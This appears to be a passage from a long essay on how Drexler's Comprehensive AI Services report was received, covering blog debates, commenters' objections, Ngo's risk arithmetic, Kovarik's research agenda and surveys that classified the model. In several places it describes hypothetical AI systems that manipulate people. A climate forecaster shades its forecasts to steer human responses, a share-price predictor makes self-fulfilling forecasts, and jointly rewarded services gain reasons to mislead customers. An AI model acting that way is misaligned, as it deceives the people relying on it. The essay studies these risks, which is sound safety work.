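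In the comments, Alexander came closer to resolving the tension. A reader had argued that the important distinction was between general and narrow systems, and that a general one would be dangerous whether people called it an agent or a service. Alexander replied that he was not sure whether a "generalist service" made sense, but that GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, might be something like one. It had a little knowledge of everything but only produced text. He thought people should ask whether services can become agents rather than whether specialists can become generalists. Shah had drawn a similar distinction in his exchange with Dai.

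Another commenter, steve3920, doubted that producing only text made a system safe. He had considered a system with no agency that learns purely by predicting the next word, and concluded that, beyond a certain level of knowledge, side effects of the learning process would sometimes make it produce manipulative text instead of honest predictions.

Alexander's second puzzle is whether services are easier to train than agents. One way to get a good general reasoner might be to let AI systems train in simulated worlds, as AlphaGo had trained by playing against itself. Because this resembles human evolution, it might produce human-like drives, and developers might not notice or might not mind. Alexander does not mention that Drexler devoted a section to this case. Drexler grants there that human-like learning may be essential for general intelligence and that it brings its own risks. But he maintains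 that skills from open-ended learning can still serve bounded tasks, and that human-like abilities do not imply human-like goals.

Some commenters gave technical reasons to expect services before agents. Eli pointed out that an agent has to choose a sequence of actions, so it must estimate the value of situations many steps ahead, which takes far more data and computing than a single prediction. Reasoner noted that AlphaGo had a perfect simulator, because the rules of Go fully describe the game, and that nobody has a comparable simulator of the real world. They were mostly right about the order, since developers trained language models to predict text before training them to act.

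The third puzzle is whether agency is separable from thinking. Animals and people choose where to look, and people also choose which books to read, whose advice to seek and which part of a problem to tackle first. Alexander thought AI had so far solved hard problems without making such choices in an agent-like way, and wondered whether systems that did would eventually outperform the rest. Gwern had made a similar point in his essay on tool AI. Commenters pointed to possible counterexamples in existing systems. AlphaGo's search chose which moves to examine, and one version of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, had to plan where to point its camera.

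OpenAI's deep research product suggests an answer, since it chooses its own sources while working on bounded tasks. Choosing what to read next is a form of agency, but it does not require a goal that outlasts the task.

Alexander took Drexler's basic insight to be that the agents Bostrom described would have to differ greatly from the AI of 2019. He imagined a system built on existing technology to make as many paperclips as possible. It would study enormous amounts of data on how people had obtained paperclips, then give its plans to a human, who would use them to make paperclips 10 per cent more effectively. Bostrom's agent would do far better, so Alexander thought there would be pressure to build it eventually. Drexler disagreed, and Alexander wrote that he did not understand why.

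He ended the post without deciding which side was right. He had shown it to a couple of people, who still thought superintelligent agents were more likely than superintelligent services, and he planned to reread both sides. He did decide that his failure to think of Drexler's position when he read Bostrom in 2014 had been "a mistake of creativity."

### Hanson on lumps

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, wrote about the report on 14 February 2019, six months before Alexander. His Overcoming Bias post *How Lumpy AI Services?* begins with Marx and Engels, who predicted that capitalism would concentrate each industry in a monopoly and then merge the monopolies into a few giant firms. Hanson sees a similar expectation in the fear that a few powerful AGI agents will take over the world.

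Hanson calls something lumpy if it comes in a few large pieces rather than many small ones, and he had long applied the idea to innovation. Bergal (2019), in *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI*, describes his question as how far AI will advance through a few big improvements rather than a steady trickle. If the trickle is the norm, no small project is likely to leap past everyone else by improving itself. In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson compared AI breakthroughs to earthquakes. One unusually big earthquake should not much change anyone's estimate of how big earthquakes tend to be. He thought AlphaGo Zero, a version of the Go program that learned entirely by playing itself, should likewise not much change estimates of how big AI breakthroughs tend to be. Two such gains in a row would be stronger evidence. Yudkowsky thought the related program AlphaZero already counted strongly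 against Hanson's view.

Hanson reads Drexler as making a comparable argument about *tasks*. A lump here is a wide set of tasks that one system can do much more efficiently than several separate systems. Either kind of lumpiness can occur without the other. A sudden breakthrough might produce many small services, and steady progress might end in one very broad system.

Hanson quotes the objections of McCluskey, Shah and Ngo, and finds that they agree with Drexler that people can observe and control the connections between services more easily than what happens inside a service. They disagree with Drexler because they expect efficiency to create large lumps, each with a scope wide enough to be frightening if it had the wrong values.

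Economists study a similar question about companies, which they call "make versus buy". A firm tends to make something itself when the work needs close coordination with its main decisions or a workable contract with a supplier would be hard to write. Otherwise buying is usually better, and smaller firms are more efficient. Hanson wrote that most scholars therefore do not expect unregulated firms to become huge, and he expected AI to follow a similar pattern. Even the best machine learning systems of the time had a lot of internal structure, and he thought systems of much larger scope would need a lot more.

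He concludes from this comparison that anyone who fears very large AI firms should first remove the things that already help technology firms grow. He lists incentives to pool patents, the fixed cost of complying with regulation, and taxes and rules that apply to trade between firms but not to work within them. He adds that new network industries lack common carrier rules, which require a network's owner to serve any customer.

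Hanson is most critical of how people concerned with AI risk treat evidence. He thinks they dismiss the history of software and business because they imagine AI as something new and unified. McCluskey had wondered whether people underestimate the services model the way they underestimate markets, but put little weight on the idea because Yudkowsky and Bostrom did not seem prone to that mistake. Hanson calls it "crazy cultish" to rely so much on two particular people's ability to resist bias.

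Economics was a sensible place to look for an answer, but the analogy confuses the size of a firm with the scope of an AI system. One firm can offer many small services, and many firms can rent the same very general model. After foundation models appeared, companies often bought AI from a supplier, as the theory predicts when buying is easier than making, but they bought large, general models.

### Had people said it before?

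Alexander wrote that Drexler's thesis now seemed "kind of common sense" to him, and he asked his readers for earlier discussions of it. Many named Hanson, who had predicted many AI systems instead of one, and others named the debate on tool AI, which was about whether a powerful system needed to be an agent. Alexander decided that the two together more or less made up Drexler's thesis, "minus some polish". When one reader, Dave Orr, pointed to Hanson, Alexander answered that he did not recall Hanson claiming that the many small systems would not be agents.

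A commenter called Said Achmiz was impatient with the review for not engaging with the debate about "tool AI", which had been going on at LessWrong since 2012. That year Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had asked Yudkowsky's institute why powerful AI could not work like Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to its user. Yudkowsky had replied at length. Another commenter, Dacyn, explained why people who knew Bostrom's book might still have missed the idea. Bostrom discusses "oracles", which answer questions, but treats them as agents that must be confined, whereas the defenders of tool AI meant a system that was not an agent and needed no confinement. Alexander suspected that he had confused the two himself.

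One reader pointed to another precedent, a 2011 argument by the computer scientist Nick Szabo that general intelligence made little sense in an economy of extreme specialisation. Even if it existed, Szabo wrote, "the specialized machines would soundly beat it in the marketplace". Drexler later made a similar claim, that unified agents offer little extra value. Hanson traced the idea of an economy of services back to Drexler, who in 1988 had proposed "agoric computing" with the computer scientist Mark Miller. In their proposal, small program modules own resources and provide services to one another. Part of what Alexander credited to Hanson had therefore been in Drexler's own work for thirty years.

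The commenters went on to hold the tool AI debate again. BlindKungFuMaster imagined a network that learns to predict the climate. It forecasts 10 degrees of warming, people act to prevent it, and the forecast turns out wrong. From this the network learns that its forecasts affect what happens. The next time it expects 10 degrees it forecasts 5, and people take countermeasures sufficient for 5 degrees. The actual warming is then

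10 − 5 = 5 degrees,

so the forecast is accurate and the planet is 5 degrees warmer. Another reader, kaathewise, blamed the operators, who had never settled whether a forecast should allow for people's response to it.

David Krueger, who was writing a doctorate on the subject, argued that a system need not care about influencing the world. He was replying to a reader who feared that a translation service might turn into an agent if Google kept training it on new conversations. Krueger wrote that designers have a lot of control over a system's incentives and can make it myopic, so that it attends only to immediate results. He added that a system could receive feedback from the world and be able to change the world without wanting to do so to get better feedback in the far future. He thought there were good reasons to worry that agency might emerge in systems nobody meant as agents, but he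 considered this only a hypothesis for the time being.

Designers do not always want myopia, however. In the comments, Gwern cited a *New York Times* report that YouTube's engineers had used reinforcement learning to choose recommendations that would keep people watching over time. A Google researcher credited the change with nearly 1 per cent more views across the site, and said it could lead users "toward a different state". Reasoner replied that commercial uses of reinforcement learning were still rare, and estimated that employers advertised about seven times as many jobs in language processing as in reinforcement learning. Even so, YouTube's recommender is the best evidence in the thread, because it is plainly a service and its owner found it profitable to give it an objective that extends beyond the next video. Drexler had counted addictive products among the risks of services, but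 a bounded service was not supposed to optimise for what its user would do later.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his forecasts about AI, agreed with Achmiz that the debate was old, and did not think Drexler had presented any major new ideas. He valued the report for its many minor new ideas and for making "the best case that can be made" for the tool side in one place instead of in scattered blog posts. He still agreed with Bostrom that agents were more likely and more dangerous, and so deserved more attention.

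Drexler had not claimed much originality either. He wrote in his preface that he had made little effort to give proper scholarly credit, and that ideas that seemed natural or familiar were best treated as "latent community knowledge". Kokotajlo's verdict is fair for several of the report's main ideas, including bounded systems and an economy of many specialised machines. It is less fair to the account of R&D automation. Drexler took the idea of feedback from I. J. Good, but argued that it could occur across a whole field of research without any machine improving itself.

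Alexander's sum leaves this out. The tool AI debate was mainly about the nature of a single system. According to AI Impacts' summary of an interview with him in September 2019, Hanson rejected the theory that AI would arrive very quickly and in a very concentrated way, and he told his interviewers that human-level AI was a century or more away. Drexler dropped the idea that AI would be concentrated in one agent but accepted that it could still arrive quickly. Alexander had misread the part of the report about research, so what remained understandably looked familiar to him.

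## Was it a forecast or a research agenda?

Even readers who found the Comprehensive AI Services model plausible disagreed about what to do with it. Researchers can use a forecast to learn what kind of AI to expect, and a research agenda to find problems to work on. A forecast may suggest good problems even if it is mistaken, or may be accurate without changing what anyone works on.

The model could be read as either a forecast or a research agenda because it was labelled mostly descriptive and partly prescriptive. In his slides, Drexler explained that the description concerns patterns in how people develop and structure AI systems, and that the prescription is to use the opportunities to improve safety that those patterns provide. His examples include competition among systems, which lets a client compare and choose, and pairs of systems in which one makes proposals and the other criticises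 them. The advice depends on the description because there would be fewer such opportunities if developers stopped building AI from parts with known jobs.

Drexler did not always separate his forecast from his research agenda. His slides include a table comparing agents with services. Most of its rows are descriptive, but the last rates autonomous AGI as "Uniquely valuable" in one model and "Needlessly risky" in the other, which is a judgement about what people should build. In the abstract published by the Future of Humanity Institute, he wrote that AI development points towards services guided by human goals and informed by strong models of human approval. This is a forecast, but he also urged people to develop such approval models as one safeguard. Later readers mixed the two as well. Lee (2021), in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, called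 the framework "a proposal" and in the next sentence wrote that Drexler "forecasts" a suite of services.

Shah thought of it as a forecast. He told a commenter that the model was "not really an approach to AI safety" and was mostly a different prediction, though he listed the report under "Technical agendas and prioritization". In the Alignment Newsletter he wrote that he was "still not sure how this should affect what research we do", because existing methods seemed to apply to services as well. His examples were preference learning, in which a system learns what people want from their choices or judgements, and recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people judge the work of a more capable system. Both help developers specify what they want, which they need to do for services as much as for agents. Developers later used human judgements to train the language models behind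 many services, so Shah was right that researchers could work on this method without first settling the forecast.

Ngo liked that the model made people say which tasks they expected AGI to perform, instead of imagining it in isolation from how people would develop and use it. But he thought it described the early steps towards AGI better than the period that worried him most, and in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* he called it "most valuable in its role as a research agenda". He wanted researchers to study AI made of modular, bounded parts and find out how it might be safer or more dangerous than the alternatives.

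That is the more measured ending he had promised Wei Dai, who opposed pushing for Drexler's scenario at least until people understood the strategic landscape better. Dai also thought any prediction about the scenario's safety would need very wide margins of error until late in the process. Neither point counts against the forecast. If services are coming anyway, Dai's question about the order in which they will arrive is a reason to study them.

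Some critics judged the model as a plan for making AI safe and found it inadequate. In a later exchange with Drexler, Nate Soares argued that people who split a system into services would either lose the core of intelligence or put enough general ability into one part to bring back the whole alignment problem. To him, this looked like an attempt to avoid the central problem. Drexler told another critic that he had not suggested the model as a solution to alignment problems, but had argued that they were likely to arise in a different setting from the one people assumed, where some would be easier to solve and others harder. This answer is consistent with his slides, but his 2019 recommendations had given critics some reason to expect a plan.

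### Ngo's arithmetic

Ngo also argued that technical researchers should concentrate on agents with unbounded goals even if a system of services became superintelligent first. He was less confident of this than of his objections to the model itself. He expected people to build such agents eventually, and did not think anyone should rely on global coordination to stop them. If both kinds of superintelligence existed, he thought services would be much less likely to cause an existential catastrophe, and that it is generally easier to take a large slice off a large risk. He gave an example with invented figures:

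a 10 per cent cut in a 50 per cent risk: 0.10 × 50 = 5 percentage points

a 90 per cent cut in a 5 per cent risk: 0.90 × 5 = 4.5 percentage points

If agents pose a larger risk than services, the modest success with agents prevents slightly more harm than the near-total success with services, and as much as removing the risk from services altogether. Ngo concluded that services should not be the main focus unless research on them was significantly more tractable than other technical safety research.

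The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on several assumptions, including Ngo's assumption that both kinds of system exist. Suppose instead that services are certain to exist and that someone builds the agents with probability *p*. Work on agents then prevents 5 × *p* points of risk on average, which is less than 4.5 whenever *p* is below 0.9. A researcher who put *p* at 0.5 would compare 2.5 points with 4.5 and choose services. Ngo thought that people would build the agents sooner or later, so the correction would have mattered little to him, but whether they would was part of his disagreement with Drexler's defenders.

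In the comments, Ngo put the argument in a form that takes this probability into account. If agents are ten times as dangerous as services, he wrote, and the chance that people eventually build them is more than 10 per cent, then agents are the bigger threat. Let *d* be the risk from services, again assuming that they will exist. The risk from agents is

*p* × 10*d*,

which is greater than *d* whenever *p* is greater than 0.1. With a 2 per cent risk from services and a 30 per cent chance that somebody builds the agents, the agents contribute 6 per cent. The factor of ten also contains an assumption about services. No probability can exceed 100 per cent, so agents can be ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe only if the risk from services is 10 per cent or less. Dai, who thought a world of services would be quite unsafe, had no reason to grant that.

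Shah agreed that Ngo's statement was "literally true" but objected to the conclusion Ngo wanted to draw from it, which he thought depended on when "eventually" was. If agents came before comprehensive services, he agreed that researchers should work on agents. If services came first, he thought it reasonable to work on services and then coordinate to prevent agents or control them from outside. He thought that confining an agent, or having a strong AI overseer supervise it, would be much more likely to work in a world that already had comprehensive services.

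This is a good objection because Ngo's example treats the two risks as separate. If research on services achieved the 90 per cent cut in his example and also let defenders reduce the risk from agents by a twentieth, it would prevent 4.5 + 2.5 = 7 points of risk. That is more than the 5 points from working on agents directly, so Ngo's ranking would reverse, though these figures are as arbitrary as his.

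Shah also pointed out that, by his count, only one person was working on Drexler's model, while tens or hundreds were working on AGI agents. Someone could therefore ask for more work on services without claiming that they were the most important case. If a hundred researchers together cut a 50 per cent risk by a tenth, they contribute an average of 0.05 percentage points each. A lone researcher who cut a 5 per cent risk by only a fiftieth would contribute 0.1 percentage points. Ngo's example is about where the field as a whole should put its main effort, so it offers little guidance on where the next researcher would be most useful.

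Ngo doubted that the defence Shah described would be available, because it needed both powerful services and very good global coordination, and he thought each unlikely. He added that if services arrived and were not very dangerous, people would probably decide that safety advocates had been wrong about existential risk, and would be less willing to coordinate against agents. Shah put the chance of a scenario like the one he had described at perhaps 5 per cent. He called this a "completely made up number", since he had no concrete idea of what would count as comprehensive services or as good coordination. He said that the right actions differ greatly from one possible future to another, and that most of his uncertainty was about which future people were in, so he did not conclude that the other 95 per cent was hopeless.

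Ngo could value the model mainly as a research agenda, but how much of the field's time it deserved still depended on the forecast of whether services would come first and for how long.

### One alternative among several

Researchers could also use the model without settling how AI was likely to develop. On 7 January 2019, the day before he posted his summary of Drexler's report, Shah (2019) listed the model in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* as one of three kinds of AI that people might build instead of a long-term optimiser. He wrote that when he entered the field he had thought of AI safety as the problem of giving an AI the right utility function, and he blamed a usually unstated assumption in the literature that any superintelligent agent must maximise some function over the long-term future. He still expected economic efficiency to favour goal-directed systems by default,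 so he wanted researchers to look for alternatives that kept the economic benefits.

| Alternative | How it would work | Why it might be safer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-setting with common sense | People set the system's goals in ordinary language, and it interprets them pragmatically | It would not stop people from giving it a new goal, because it would know that they did not want that |
| Corrigible AI | Shah referred readers to Paul Christiano, who uses the word for AI that helps people stay in control and correct it | People could repair mistakes |
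| Comprehensive AI services | Many services, each bounded and working in separate episodes, interact to solve hard problems | No single service optimises over the long term |

For the first alternative, Shah suggested a system that infers and follows human norms. He thought norms were probably much easier to learn than values, since most people seem to infer them very accurately.

He illustrated services with a planner and an executor. The planner learns to produce a good plan for a particular goal within an hour. The executor takes the plan, works on the next step for an hour, and leaves instructions for the step after that. Shah noted that each service could still be goal-directed within its hour. A series of hour-long jobs can also carry out a plan that lasts for years. Dai would soon raise much the same difficulty about plan makers.

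Shah acknowledged that one could describe all three alternatives as maximisers. One could treat the services, for example, as optimising their total reward over all time instead of the reward for the current episode. He did not want researchers to build that version, because a small error in the goal would again be disastrous. He hoped for systems whose safe behaviour came from the way they reasoned, so that it would make no sense to ask what would happen if the utility function were slightly wrong. He did not claim to know how to build such systems, only that nobody yet knew enough to rule them out.

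On this list, the model only has to be possible and competitive enough for people to choose it, even if it is wrong as a prediction. But Shah used just one part of Drexler's argument, the bounded service. He didn't need R&D automation or the claim that services would come before agents, the parts he usually emphasised when he explained the model as a forecast.

Dai asked whether Shah was more optimistic about these alternatives than about goal-directed agents, or pessimistic about both. Dai himself was about equally pessimistic about the two. He wrote that goal-directed agents had a body of theory that might one day let researchers reason rigorously about their safety. They were also economically efficient without further work, whereas the builders of an alternative had to achieve efficiency and safety together, and competition might push them back towards something like an agent. And an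 agent with the right goal might avoid the weaknesses of human judgement, which any approach that kept people in charge would inherit.

Shah was more hopeful, mainly because he thought an adequate solution without a formal theory would very likely be good enough. On efficiency, he replied that some chance of causing a catastrophe makes a system less efficient, if its builders can be persuaded of the danger. He conceded that an agent aimed at what idealised humans would want could deal with the failings of real humans, and that it was unclear whether the alternatives could.

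Dai added that a theory also helps people think clearly when reasoning informally, and that he found it confusing to think about corrigible AI without one. Shah strongly agreed, and called this the biggest drawback of trying to build AI that is not goal-directed. Other commenters still added to the list. Steven Byrnes proposed a question-answering system that never models the effects of its own answers, and so could not try to manipulate anyone.

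### Kovarik's systems of services

Vojta Kovarik and several collaborators tried to supply some of the missing theory for services. In the 2019/2020 AI Safety Research Program, they planned to survey the technical problems in Drexler's model and study one in detail. They soon found that they did not know how to define the basic concepts, how to model the problems, or even what the problems were. Kovarik wrote up the group's ideas in a document, which he introduced in *AI Services as a Research Paradigm* (2020). He wrote that Drexler's report offered many useful insights but put less emphasis on how to use them for technical research.

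The group broadened Drexler's framing in two ways. They included AI services that fall well short of matching a general intelligence, because they thought AI could become dangerous once it was radically transformative. They also included services performed by people, since even very advanced AI would probably be entangled with human work, and one can see a company or government office as a cluster of services. A hospital that uses one program to read scans and another to book operations, with doctors making decisions in between, would count as a single system.

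Kovarik's document contains a simple abstract model of such a system. Each service takes inputs, produces outputs and has a loss function, a measure of error that its developers reduce in training. The services connect to one another, and people may provide some of them. Suppose that one service turns an input *x* into *f*(*x*) and passes the result to another, which computes *g*. The output of the pair is

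*g*(*f*(*x*)).

Developers may train *f* and *g* to do well on separate measures, neither of which has to reflect whether the final output is good for the people who receive it. A text service that maximises clicks and a recommendation service that maximises viewing time could both perform perfectly and still leave their users misinformed.

The document also lists research questions and proposes a way to classify them, for instance by whether a problem involves one human or many. The questions cover unemployment, system maintenance, blackmail and side-channel attacks, in which an attacker learns secrets from indirect signs such as how long a computation takes. Others concern how errors spread between services, how a system handles changes in its environment or users, and how unwanted agency might appear.

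Some of these problems, such as correlated failures, belong to the whole system. Two services might check the same work and each miss 5 per cent of errors. If their failures are independent, an error gets past both with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 1 error in 400. If both are built on the same model and miss exactly the same errors, the second check adds nothing and 1 error in 20 gets through. Testing each service on its own would not reveal the difference. The problem has become more practical since 2020 because many services now share a few foundation models.

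Kovarik suggested that researchers could formalise the basic concepts, or map out the hypotheses scattered through Drexler's report and examine them one at a time. His example was Drexler's claim that nobody will have a compelling reason to replace narrow services with an agent. They could also look for a definition of agency that separates a fully automated system of services from an agent with similar abilities, and ask whether "aligning" means the same thing for both. Kovarik also wanted to know whether economic pressure favours general algorithms over narrow ones, which Shah, Ngo and Drexler had been arguing over since January 2019 without a formal model.

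He also liked the framework because he thought it might make AI easier to discuss with the public, policy specialists and AI researchers outside the community concerned with the long-term future, since AI in 2020 took the form of services. He hoped to pass some problems on to existing fields as well. If people automated the police, for example, parts of law would seem to become part of AI. He thought AI ethics was worth engaging, but warned that only people experienced in communicating such ideas should try, because a clumsy attempt could make researchers in that field resistant to the ideas.

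### Whose problems were they?

Rohin Shah questioned the document's basic definitions. Kovarik had defined a task by an initial state and one or more desired end states, so that performing the task means bringing about the change. Shah objected that becoming "supreme ruler of the world" is a task under this definition, and that a machine that twitches at random also completes a task and would count as a service. Kovarik answered that the definition of a service might be at fault, though he was content to call the twitching machine a service that nobody would pay for. He gave the example of a builder, who could construct a house in a service-like way, by asking routine questions, picking a standard design and following the instructions, or could work very much like an agent.

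Shah said that the definitions together failed to capture the essential difference between a service and an agent, and he did not mind which one was at fault. In the house example, both builders start from the same empty plot and finish with the same house, so a definition that mentions only the beginning and the end cannot distinguish them. Drexler's own definition also limits the time and resources a system uses, which at least excludes a builder who takes over the city's cement supply.

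His other criticism was that the research questions were too broad. They seemed to him part of the question of how to design a good society that can handle technological development, and mostly not specific to AI or to Drexler's model. He agreed that somebody should work on them, but he would look for economists and political theorists to do it, and he would not call the work technical AI alignment. He rather wished that Kovarik had written the document without AI safety researchers in mind.

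Michael Dennis, another commenter, replied that this breadth was "the main point of CAIS". He said the model turned many AI safety problems into problems of making a good society, including one made up only of AI systems. People could learn from how human societies had managed this, though it had taken a lot of work and they had often failed. Shah thought the perspective worthwhile but still saw no need for AI researchers. Dennis answered that laws, norms and contracts would not be enough by themselves. Somebody had to make AI systems that behave towards one another as people do when laws and contracts exist, and that required understanding how AI systems interact.

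Kovarik suspected that Dennis and Shah were imagining different cases. Dennis seemed to have in mind the parts of society that would consist mostly of AI, where AI researchers would have to work with experts in whatever was being automated. Shah seemed to mean the parts that would remain human, such as dealing with unemployment, and Kovarik agreed that AI researchers were the wrong people for that. He still thought unemployment could affect safety, since it would be bad to finish building AGI in a country on the edge of civil war. But he admitted that his list might be too broad and too loosely tied to AI.

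Shah's criticism is fair for unemployment and much of the list, but not for correlated failures or the unwanted emergence of agency, which depend on how developers train and connect the systems.

Shah had commented on Kovarik's post with the summary he planned for the Alignment Newsletter. He noted that little follow-up research had appeared since Drexler's report, which the document attributed to the difficulty of formalising Drexler's concepts of tasks and services. He then described the abstract model and mentioned the list of problems. He had expected questions specific to AI but found the list very broad.

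Kovarik accepted these points but thought they gave a misleading impression of the whole. Readers would think the text centered on the abstract model, which he had not intended. Shah himself had remarked, while reading, that the document did not use the model anywhere else. Kovarik also regretted the omission of the examples and the section on classifying research questions, which he considered as important as the list. He worried that readers would conclude he had raised no technical problems, when several were technical or had important technical parts. He added that most classical AI safety problems also appear in systems of services, either inside a single service or across the whole system, though he did not yet know how to translate between the two.

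Shah had already sent out the newsletter when he saw these objections, so he apologised and corrected the copy on LessWrong. The new summary put the classification first, then the list of problems, and presented the abstract model as something researchers could build on later. He said he had left out the classification to save words, and he did not add the examples. In his accompanying opinion, he added the prevention of correlated errors to his sample of problems and said that none of this made the problems unimportant. But he still expected that they could best be tackled by many different fields, and did not think they were important for "AI researchers in particular to focus on".

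## How did surveys and literature reviews classify it?

Drexler's report was hard to classify. Shah had put it among the research agendas in his newsletter while telling readers that it was mostly a prediction. Over the next few years, other writers listed the model as a way of building safe AI, a group of disputed hypotheses, an objection to the usual argument for AI risk and an approach to understanding superintelligence. Two researchers wrote a long report on closely related problems without citing it. Sorting work by organisation avoided this problem, since it placed the report with the Future of Humanity Institute's other output.

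### As a safety framework

The most formal treatment was *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, June 2019). Its four authors, all at DeepMind, diagrammed the best-known proposals for safe AGI in a single notation so that readers could compare them. They defined a framework as a way of building or training an AI system, or of placing it in an environment where it learns or achieves some goal, and a safety framework as one that its designers intend to highlight or address a safety problem. They classified comprehensive AI services as a safety framework and described it in two short paragraphs and a diagram.

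In a causal influence diagram, every node is a variable. Squares represent an agent's decisions, and diamonds represent its utilities, which it tries to maximize. Most arrows mean that one variable causally influences another. Dotted arrows into a decision show the only information the agent can use to make it.

In their diagram of the services model, each service has its own decision and utility nodes, marked in its own colour, and one service's output can be another's input. In a small example drawn by the same rules, a customer asks for a hotel, a finder service picks out suitable hotels, and a writer service turns the list into a recommendation.

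| Node | Kind | What points to it |
|---|---|---|
| *Q*, the customer's request | Ordinary variable | Nothing |
| *A*(finder), the list of hotels | Decision | Dotted arrow from *Q* |
| *U*(finder), the accuracy of the list | Utility | *Q* and *A*(finder) |
| *A*(writer), the recommendation | Decision | Dotted arrow from *A*(finder) |
| *U*(writer), the clarity of the text | Utility | *A*(finder) and *A*(writer) |

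The finder chooses its list to maximise the expected value of *U*(finder) given *Q*. The writer doesn't receive the request, so it maximises the expected value of *U*(writer) given the list alone.

The notation is useful because it shows what each system could gain by influencing something else. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that predicts share prices. If people trust its forecast that a company's shares will be worthless in a week, the company may go bankrupt, and the system then receives full reward for an accurate answer. The diagram shows a path from the answer to the state of the world and from there to the reward, so the system has an incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions.

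The same test applies to the hotel services, although Everitt and colleagues do not take their analysis of services this far. No path leads from the finder's list through the writer's decision to *U*(finder), so the finder gains nothing by manipulating the writer. Now suppose that the developers reward both services whenever the customer makes a booking. This creates the path

*A*(finder) → *A*(writer) → booking → *U*(finder),

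and the finder has a reason to list hotels that the writer will make sound attractive, even if they suit the customer badly. Drexler had told Shah that developers could jointly tune services that often work together. If they tune them towards a shared result, they add a path of this kind.

A short-term goal in Drexler's model is easy to diagram, because the service has no utility nodes for later dates. A limit on computing power is harder to show, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that concerns about bounded rationality "do not show up prominently" in an analysis of rational incentives. They also mention, in one sentence, that the general framework allows services to develop and train other services. Their simple diagram covers services that pass their outputs to one another, so the R&D automation from which Drexler derived the whole model becomes optional.

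Everitt and colleagues also change Drexler's emphasis when they write that he locates the main safety concern in large collections of AI services rather than in a single agent. Drexler did worry about what interacting services might do, but he mainly presented the collection as a safer route than agents and a defence against them. The examples Everitt and colleagues give are one service that provides a world model, another that plans and a third that makes decisions. These are the faculties of a single agent divided among services, so together they look more like the assembly that worried Wei Dai than like Drexler's translator.

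Everitt and colleagues divided frameworks into those based on reinforcement learning and those based on answering questions, and they listed services in the second group, after debate and iterated amplification. They said that question-answering systems are safer in some respects because they do not act directly on the world or plan for the long term. That describes a translator but not a self-driving car, and Drexler uses both as examples. They put tool AI under supervised learning, although several of Scott Alexander's readers thought that Drexler had mostly restated the tool AI debate.

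Everitt and colleagues represented Drexler's view most faithfully when they described the limits of their own method. Their diagrams treat a system as an agent whenever doing so predicts its behaviour well, a policy the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. They grant that people can see a system of services as a collection of agents, but add that the overall system "does not naturally fit into this view". This is close to Drexler's claim that a system of rational agents need not itself behave as a rational agent.

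*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), by alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, used selection criteria that suited Drexler's model less well. Hubinger chose approaches that directly build advanced AI through machine learning. Each needed a component for outer alignment, meaning that the training objective matches what people want, and one for inner alignment, meaning that the trained system really pursues that objective. He also asked whether each training process could compete with others, and whether the finished system would do what people want advanced AI for.

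Drexler had discussed the last question at length, since he and Shah had argued over whether services could match a unified agent. But he had not specified a training process. His model describes how many systems, trained in many ways, might fit together and what that would mean for safety. A developer could use one of Hubinger's proposals to train a single service in Drexler's collection, so the proposals did not compete with his model.

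### As a set of disputed hypotheses

Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah linked the model to five separate hypotheses instead of assigning it to a category. *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019) maps the questions that divide alignment researchers, with arrows showing how an answer to one question makes other answers, scenarios or research approaches more or less plausible. Cottier and Shah named Drexler's model as one of the map's main areas, and Drexler was among those who commented on drafts. They defined the model only by its full name and a pointer to Drexler's report, which they recommended as reading on each of the five hypotheses.

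| Question on the map | The answer in Drexler's model |
|---|---|
| Will the first AGI be best modelled as a single, unbounded, goal-directed agent? | No |
| Do such agents offer a worthwhile advantage over other broadly superintelligent systems? | Very little |
| With equal resources, is a modular collection more competent than one integrated system? | It can at least match it |
| Will AI still lack long-term, cross-domain goals as people automate AI research? | Yes, unless somebody sets out to build agents |
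| Is a self-improving system more likely than automated research spread over many systems? | No |

In this form, readers can accept part of the model and reject the rest, as most of its first readers had done. Shah accepted that services would come first but expected integrated systems to overtake them, so he agreed with Drexler on the first question and disagreed on the third. Cottier and Shah note in their comments that some people similarly think a future of services is probable but still believe there will be an incentive to build agents.

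They also define AGI more broadly than Drexler defines an AGI agent. They count any system, agent or not, that at least matches people at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks. Under this definition, Drexler's model is one possible form of AGI instead of an alternative to it.

The third question assumes that both sides have the same resources, a condition the earlier argument often lacked. Cottier and Shah thought that modular systems would gain from specialisation but would need more resources to share information and to make sure that each part served the whole. Humans specialise heavily despite their general ability to learn, which might count in favour of modules, though Cottier and Shah suggested that the brain's limited size could explain it. The success of end-to-end training and the apparent integration of the human mind count against modules. In Shah's later view, the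 answer depends on how much data and computing both sides have, so a single yes or no is inadequate.

Cottier and Shah considered the first question a strong crux, a point on which much of the wider disagreement depends. Someone who expects a goal-directed agent has more reason to fear an uncontrollable superintelligence and to want something close to a proof that a system is safe before anyone runs it, while someone who doesn't can more easily hope to correct mistakes as they appear. They thought progress on the question would require clearer notions of agency and goal-directedness, concepts that had also troubled the people trying to separate services from agents.

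The map covers less of Drexler's report than its reading list suggests. A commenter pointed out that it deals with accidents and leaves out both the misuse of AI and the ways AI might worsen other dangers, such as nuclear war. The commenter thought this limit sensible but wanted Cottier and Shah to state it more clearly. The limit also explains why the five questions leave out Drexler's security services, which he meant to hold back hostile people as well as badly designed machines.

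The map had some influence on later attempts to chart the field. Posts that link to it include Jack Koch's map of the conceptual territory, from February 2021, and the introduction to a project on modelling the risks of transformative AI, from August 2021. These links do not show how much of Drexler's model the writers kept.

### As an objection to the standard argument

Shah returned to Drexler's model in his *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, published in January 2020. The review links to more than 300 articles, selected from about 500, yet it gives the model its own sub-heading, with three paragraphs in the long version and one sentence in the short one. Shah placed it under "Basic analysis of AI risk", directly after a discussion of whether powerful systems must be goal-directed.

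Shah begins that part of the review with the standard argument that a powerful AI system will behave like an expected utility maximiser, and reports the objection that every system trivially does so. He then introduces Drexler's model as a different objection, which disputes that there will be a single, highly competent agent.

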